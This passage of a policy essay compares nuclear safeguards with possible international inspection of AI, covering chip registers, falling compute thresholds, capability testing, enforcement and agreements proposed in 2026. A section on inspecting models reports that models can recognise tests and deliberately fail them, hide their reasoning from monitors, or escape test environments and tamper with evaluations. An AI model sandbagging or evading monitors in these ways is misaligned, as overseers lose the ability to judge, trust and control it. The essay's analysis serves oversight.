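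Smugglers would try to keep chips out of the register. Belfield judged in 2024 that AI chip smuggling was relatively small, but that judgement is two years old, and tighter controls would give smugglers more to gain. An audit might show that 1,000 chips were missing without showing where they had gone. The agency would also have to find out who held the chips sold before the register began, much as inspectors in South Africa had to work out how much uranium a plant had enriched years earlier.

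AI chips soon become outdated, which gives inspectors one advantage they don't have with plutonium, since plutonium separated decades ago can still be used in a bomb. A company that wants to stay among the leaders has to keep buying new chips from the few suppliers that inspectors can watch.

Counting chips does not help inspectors track a finished model. A model is a file of numbers called weights, which a thief can copy without removing anything. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the store is 8 kg short, even if measurement errors hide the loss, whereas an inventory of models would still balance after a copy was stolen. The thief can then run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train.

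Security at AI companies matters more because accounting cannot reveal the theft of a model. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels. At the third, a company could probably stop criminal gangs or its own employees from stealing a model, but no AI company met that level when Belfield wrote his paper. Stopping a government's spies would require a higher level.

### A threshold that keeps falling

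An AI agency would need its own version of the significant quantity. Governments have mostly based their thresholds on the number of computing operations used in training. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and several other rules and proposals have used 10²⁶. A compute threshold is useful because developers can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

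The trouble is that better algorithms let developers get the same result with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. From this they estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability was falling, and found a gain in efficiency of about sixfold a year. At that rate:

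operations needed after *t* years = operations needed now ÷ 6ᵗ

The table shows what this would mean for a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. It assumes a 90-day training run on chips that each use 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice.

| | Operations needed | Chips needed | Power needed | Plutonium in one significant quantity |
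|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 8 kg |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts | 8 kg |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 1.3 megawatts | 8 kg |

A site with 32,000 chips would be hard to hide. A smuggler could collect 900 much more easily, and a satellite would have trouble distinguishing the building that housed them from others that use about a megawatt. The number of chips needed would fall even faster with newer chips, which each do more calculations. It would fall more slowly for a developer that did not know the best algorithms, many of which companies keep secret.

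A fixed compute threshold can miss advanced models. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, which reports on a December post by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Some of those models advanced the state of the art. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a 10²⁶ threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June the company has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, that tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress.

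Other experts, cited by Ansari, have proposed raising the EU's threshold instead, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because developers use more compute every year and a fixed threshold would cover more and more models. A low threshold makes inspectors spend time on many harmless models, while a high one misses some capable ones. An agency would have to keep revising whatever threshold it chose, whereas the IAEA still plans inspections around quantities proposed in 1977.

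Belfield conceded in 2024 that his plan would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. They have, and this weakens his case more than any of the objections he answered. But McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI research, and a developer with both the best algorithms and the most chips can train a stronger model than one with the algorithms alone. Inspectors could therefore track the largest data centres to decide where to look first, but they could not be sure that every dangerous model came from one of those sites.

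### Measuring the model instead

If compute is a poor guide, inspectors could try to measure the model itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower number means better predictions. Each company would promise not to go below a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models.

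Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but thought pretraining loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. OpenAI's older models are an example of how much this matters. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of a general index, according to IT之家.

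| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Companies also measure loss on different texts and in different units, so their figures cannot be compared directly, as Faisal explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). An agency could solve that problem by testing every model on the same secret text, but the test would still miss whatever a model learned in the second stage.

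Testing finished models covers both stages. Ho and colleagues describe the relationship between a model's ability and its score on a test with this formula:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how quickly the score rises. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. When α(C − D) is 4, the score is 98%, and when it is 6, the score is 99.8%. Tests therefore stop being informative once models' capabilities far exceed their difficulty. For a while, researchers could use poor scores on the hardest tests as evidence of what models could not do. By early 2026 models were mastering those tests too, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026).

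Even a good test of AI capability lacks a unit like the kilogram, which makes sixteen kilograms of plutonium always twice as much as eight. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, so the same ten-point rise can be a small advance in one part of the scale and a large one in another. Inspectors could use test scores to rank models, but governments would find it harder to agree on which score should count as dangerous.

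### Must the inspector be as capable as the system?

An inspector can weigh uranium without knowing how to build a bomb, but Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that an inspector must be as capable as an AI system to judge it. If so, an agency inspecting AI would lose its ability to judge models just as they became most dangerous.

He argues that a test can show that a model has a skill but cannot prove that it lacks one. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 3% of the time would still fail 100 independent attempts in a row about one time in 20. That success rate might be enough for someone who could run the model thousands of times. Inspectors may also ask in the wrong way, or never think of the task at all.

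Models can also recognise tests. Rost cites research in which they did so with nearly 80% accuracy, and he reports that they adjust their behaviour. If a model could do a task half the time, but recognised 80% of its tests and deliberately failed those, its measured success rate would be only 10%. Inspectors given the weights and training records might still be unable to work out what the model would do outside a test.

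Rost offers his wider conclusions as hypotheses, based on one person's ratings of six existing systems of oversight. His claim about inspectors is also too broad, because people can often recognise a success they could not have achieved themselves. For example, an inspector who could never break into a secure computer can still see that a model has done it. The main difficulty is showing that a model *cannot* do something.

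Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty, as the IAEA acknowledged in Iraq. But an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested, a problem inspectors don't have when they weigh uranium.

Kaplan proposes letting AI do some of the inspecting. He thinks if developers strengthen separate monitoring models as their main models grow, the monitors can catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation. He also wants tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and outside auditors who work inside the companies. Inspectors would then need a capable monitor, but would not have to match the model's abilities on their own.

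That is a reasonable reply, but Kaplan accepts that monitoring may get harder. More capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and when asked to, Claude Mythos 5.1 controlled the content of its written reasoning better than earlier models did. An international agency would also need a monitor it could trust, and the companies best able to build one are those it would be inspecting.

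Regulators could also avoid this problem by writing rules that do not depend on judging a model's abilities. Rost himself points out that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works. Inspectors could confirm that a known data centre was off by reading its electricity meter and checking the machines. They could count the chips in a building and, if someone builds reliable meters, the operations those chips had performed. A ban on training runs above a certain size would therefore be much easier to check than a ban on models with a particular dangerous skill, although better algorithms would gradually make the size limit less protective.

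## Access, membership and enforcement in an AI agreement

Inspectors could check fairly well whether known data centres complied with a limit on the size of training runs, but only in countries that let them in. Governments would need a reason to accept inspections, and somebody would have to act when a state or company broke the rules.

Nuclear history offers many examples of how to arrange access, membership and enforcement, but they are not necessarily the best designs. Röhrlich points out that governments adopted the nuclear controls they were willing to accept, not the most foolproof ones. She also doubts that nuclear technology, unlike AI, had a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She writes that most nuclear crises were disputes about where that line was.

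### What access could buy

The IAEA offered nuclear help to states that accepted inspection. In Belfield's version for AI, only countries whose rules met an international agency's standards could import the most advanced chips, and governments would let their own companies build up large numbers of chips only if the companies accepted oversight. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five international security agreements, suggests that members could also share safe applications of AI.

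How much influence a supplier keeps depends on what it supplies. Taiwan's need for American reactor fuel gave the United States influence year after year, whereas Canada could not take back the plutonium that India had made. AI offers a similar range:

| What a state receives | Can the supplier withdraw it later? | Nearest nuclear parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the supplier's computers | Yes, at once | Electricity from a neighbour's reactor |
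| Rented compute | Yes, but the state keeps any model it has trained | Reactor fuel |
| Advanced chips | No, though they become outdated | A research reactor |
| A copy of a model's weights | No | Centrifuge designs |

Suppliers would prefer the first row, but it does the least for a state that wants to be independent of them.

An AI agency would also have to decide what to withhold, as the IAEA did when it stopped helping with enrichment and reprocessing in 1977. Anthropic's proposed rules for advanced AI, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would require tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Automated research is the closest to enrichment, because a state that had it could develop the other capabilities itself. Governments also have good reasons to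 want many of these capabilities. A model that finds software flaws can help repair or exploit them. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release because of hackers, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The agency might therefore have to withhold much of what would persuade a state to join.

Fear of a fuel cut-off was rarely the main reason for building an enrichment plant, but fear of being cut off may matter more in AI. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN accused developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' technology, according to CNN's *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI*. But China also wants to narrow the American lead, and a guaranteed supply of foreign models would not achieve that. The United States has little wish to share in any case. After meeting Xi Jinping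 in September 2026, President Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead and he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Access probably has more influence on countries that do not expect to lead. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has special access to American ones. In September Britain stayed out of a Norwegian and Finnish initiative for global AI rules, which more than 20 countries supported. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister who thought Britain should have joined, said this access was partly why the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. If he is right, access did influence an ally, but by discouraging it from joining an international effort.

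A restriction on chips can reward restraint only if a country can get it lifted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That may preserve the American lead, but an unconditional ban gives China no reason to admit inspectors. The United States could offer to relax the ban in return for inspections. China would have to believe that offer despite the American withdrawal from the Iran deal.

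### Binding the states that lead

The NPT puts most of the inspection burden on states without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that copied this would require inspections in countries that train no advanced models and largely exempt the United States and China, whose companies lead the field.

Treaties between the nuclear powers are a better precedent. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, exchanged data and agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. The first treaty let inspectors stay at certain sites around the clock and search every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Each side had to accept the same inspections it demanded of the other, which made the arrangement easier to defend at home.

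Such a treaty depends on relations between two governments. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the latest one, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could send inspectors to check.

Negotiators of a wider agreement would have to decide how much power to give the countries that lead in AI. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its Board for states with advanced nuclear technology. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the chemical weapons ban, reserves seats for the countries with the most advanced chemical industries in each region. Reserved seats give powerful states a reason to join, but they also let those states vote on their own cases.

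Voting rules can matter even more than seats. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, decides everything by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has used this rule to obstruct updates to the control lists and that the other members have no procedure for expelling it. A similar deadlock would quickly ruin an AI agreement based on a compute threshold, because members would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved. One solution would be to let technical staff lower the threshold unless a large majority of members objected.

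The United States and China have started with narrower aims. In May 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24. In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold AI talks in November. This resembles the Cold War cooperation between rivals that Coe and Vaynman describe. Such cooperation could make AI-assisted terrorism less likely, but it would not limit what either country builds for itself.

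Any treaty would also need national laws, because treaties bind governments, whereas private companies train most advanced models. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by requiring each member to pass laws and set up a national authority to apply them.

### Votes, vetoes and withdrawal

Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can impose sanctions. Wasil (2024) argues in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that enforcement therefore depends on the major powers, which can protect an ally or abandon an agreement. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 for violating the chemical weapons ban, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked stronger action in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's council, but the OPCW did not open an official investigation.

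The problem would be worse under an AI agreement, because the United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions. Referring either country to the Council would achieve almost nothing.

One remedy is to make action automatic unless enough members vote to stop it. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a "challenge inspection" of another, at as little as 12 hours' notice. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's council can cancel the inspection only by a three-quarters majority. Under such a rule, Syria's defenders on the IAEA's Board would have needed 27 of its 35 votes to block the 2011 finding, but only six members voted against it.

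The 2015 Iran deal applied the same principle through a procedure for restoring sanctions that no country could veto, but using it in 2025 did not get inspectors into the bombed sites. Fixed penalties may also make governments hesitate to report a small violation if a report automatically triggers severe punishment.

A compromise would be to set only the first penalty in advance. For example, chip deliveries could stop after 30 days of refused access, with any further sanctions left to a vote. That might hurt a country that imports its chips, but it would do much less to the United States, home to five of the six companies that Belfield wants to start his chip register.

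Penalties would also have to come much faster than they have in nuclear cases. Iran's case took three and a half years to reach the Security Council. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, the compute needed for a given model would fall by a factor of about 530 in that time. A model that needed 32,000 chips when inspectors caught the violation would need about 60 by the time of the referral.

Withdrawal is another weak point. The NPT requires three months' notice, about as long as the 90-day training run in the earlier example. If an AI agreement used the same period, a government could announce its withdrawal, start a banned training run and finish it as its obligations ended. Negotiators could require a longer notice period and keep any chips supplied under the agreement open to inspection after a state leaves. But once inspectors had gone, the other members could only refuse to sell that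 state new chips and wait for its old ones to become outdated.

Wasil thinks a temporary agreement could still be worthwhile, because it would be meant to give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI. He imagines it lasting 10, 30 or 50 years. North Korea's plutonium freeze lasted eight years, but nothing in that time made its reactor less dangerous. A pause in AI could achieve more if safety research continued during it, although research on better algorithms might continue too.

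### Keeping inspectors from becoming spies

A register of AI chips could help an enemy choose targets by revealing smaller sites that are hard to find from above. Iran fears that nuclear inspection results would also help its enemies choose targets. Theft is probably a greater danger, since an inspector who learned a company's best training methods could help another country build the same model with fewer chips.

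In 2001 the United States rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly out of concern for commercial secrets. It also argued that a cheating state could still hide work at undeclared sites. That argument had some merit, but the convention's lack of inspections has done harm. From 1973 to 1991 the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people, and the world learned of it only from defectors.

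Inspectors could make some checks without learning what a chip is computing. In a method Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer suggests that the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run.

Judging whether a model is safe takes much deeper access. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not providing everything that phrase implies, partly to protect their intellectual property. They would presumably show even less to a team that included inspectors from a rival country. Each government could let its own inspectors do the most sensitive work, but other governments would then have to trust conclusions they could not check.

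### Agreements and proposals at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, governments and companies had several partial arrangements in place or under discussion. The table compares who each arrangement would bind and what would happen to a violator.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies, voluntarily | Auditors the companies hire | None |
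| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six states and several companies, voluntarily | Independent experts | None announced |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | European Commission | Fines and loss of market access |
| UN secretary-general's proposal, November 2026 | UN members, if they agree to it | Independent oversight, not yet designed | None specified |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Developers of advanced models under US law | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Government could block training or release |

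Under the White House Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the controls, hire outside auditors and put board committees in charge of fixing problems. President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the companies' results may be hard to compare.

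The White House published the first deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to hire auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no deadline for the auditors to finish. The Accord is more like the Biological Weapons Convention than the IAEA, because it relies mainly on its members to police themselves. Outside auditors improve on self-reporting alone, though the companies choose them.

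The Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron organised, includes a promise to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public database. Governments also plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). These channels may be the most useful provision, because employees of an AI company may know about a hidden model long before outsiders do. Inspectors in Iraq similarly learned of the crash programme only after a defection.

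The states that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. Neither the United States nor China signed the commitments, but the American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU, and neither country's government can veto a fine. But a company could keep its most capable model out of Europe and use it only for its own research elsewhere. The law also exempts systems made solely for military use.

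In November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to develop a broader, "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. His term ends at the new year, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. Trump had already told the UN in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI.

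Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" that would include independent checks on AI developers, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. The G20 has no inspectors and cannot impose sanctions. Burnham will not host its leaders until November 2027, and he has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

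### Would new rules protect the leading companies?

Amodei published his plan for American legislation on 30 November. Companies would have to assess an advanced model's risks before training or using it, admit outside evaluators and meet safety thresholds before going further. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The government could block models it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

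The waiting period would only loosely limit the pace of development, because a company that waited 90 days and then trained for 90 days could still produce two generations of models a year. The safety thresholds could slow it much more, depending on who set them and how strictly.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but companies that make many small custom models cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Vice President JD Vance thought the companies' request for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", as quoted in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

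The framework that Anthropic published earlier in 2026 partly addresses the objection about costs. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt, but the exemption would also cover a small company that found a much more efficient way to train a dangerous model, or that adapted a larger company's model and removed its safeguards. Applying the rules to such companies would bring back the costs that Sacks objects to.

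In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks also said that METR, which evaluated Anthropic, was too closely tied to the company's investors and staff to be independent. This concern is serious because an inspectorate has little value if other companies and governments think it favours one developer. The White House Accord has a similar weakness, since each company hires its own auditor. An auditor chosen and paid by a public body would address both problems better.

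Sacks also argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down on their own, because they lead the field and need nobody's permission. They can do some of this, and Anthropic says it has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that does not. Sacks told the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but in the same post he accused them of wanting to form a cartel. A law that applied to every leading developer would avoid the need for a private agreement between competitors.

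He also accused the companies of wanting official approval to replace product liability. Amodei rejects this in his November plan, according to thezvi, who quotes him as writing that companies should remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have followed the new rules.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could stop companies from writing reports that comply but reveal little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei opposes a ban or a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. His first reason applies mainly to a pause by the United States alone, and would be much weaker if China accepted the same limits and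 inspectors could check them. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and may find some Republican support for AI legislation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). They would still have to overcome opposition from Trump, who prefers to let AI companies police themselves.
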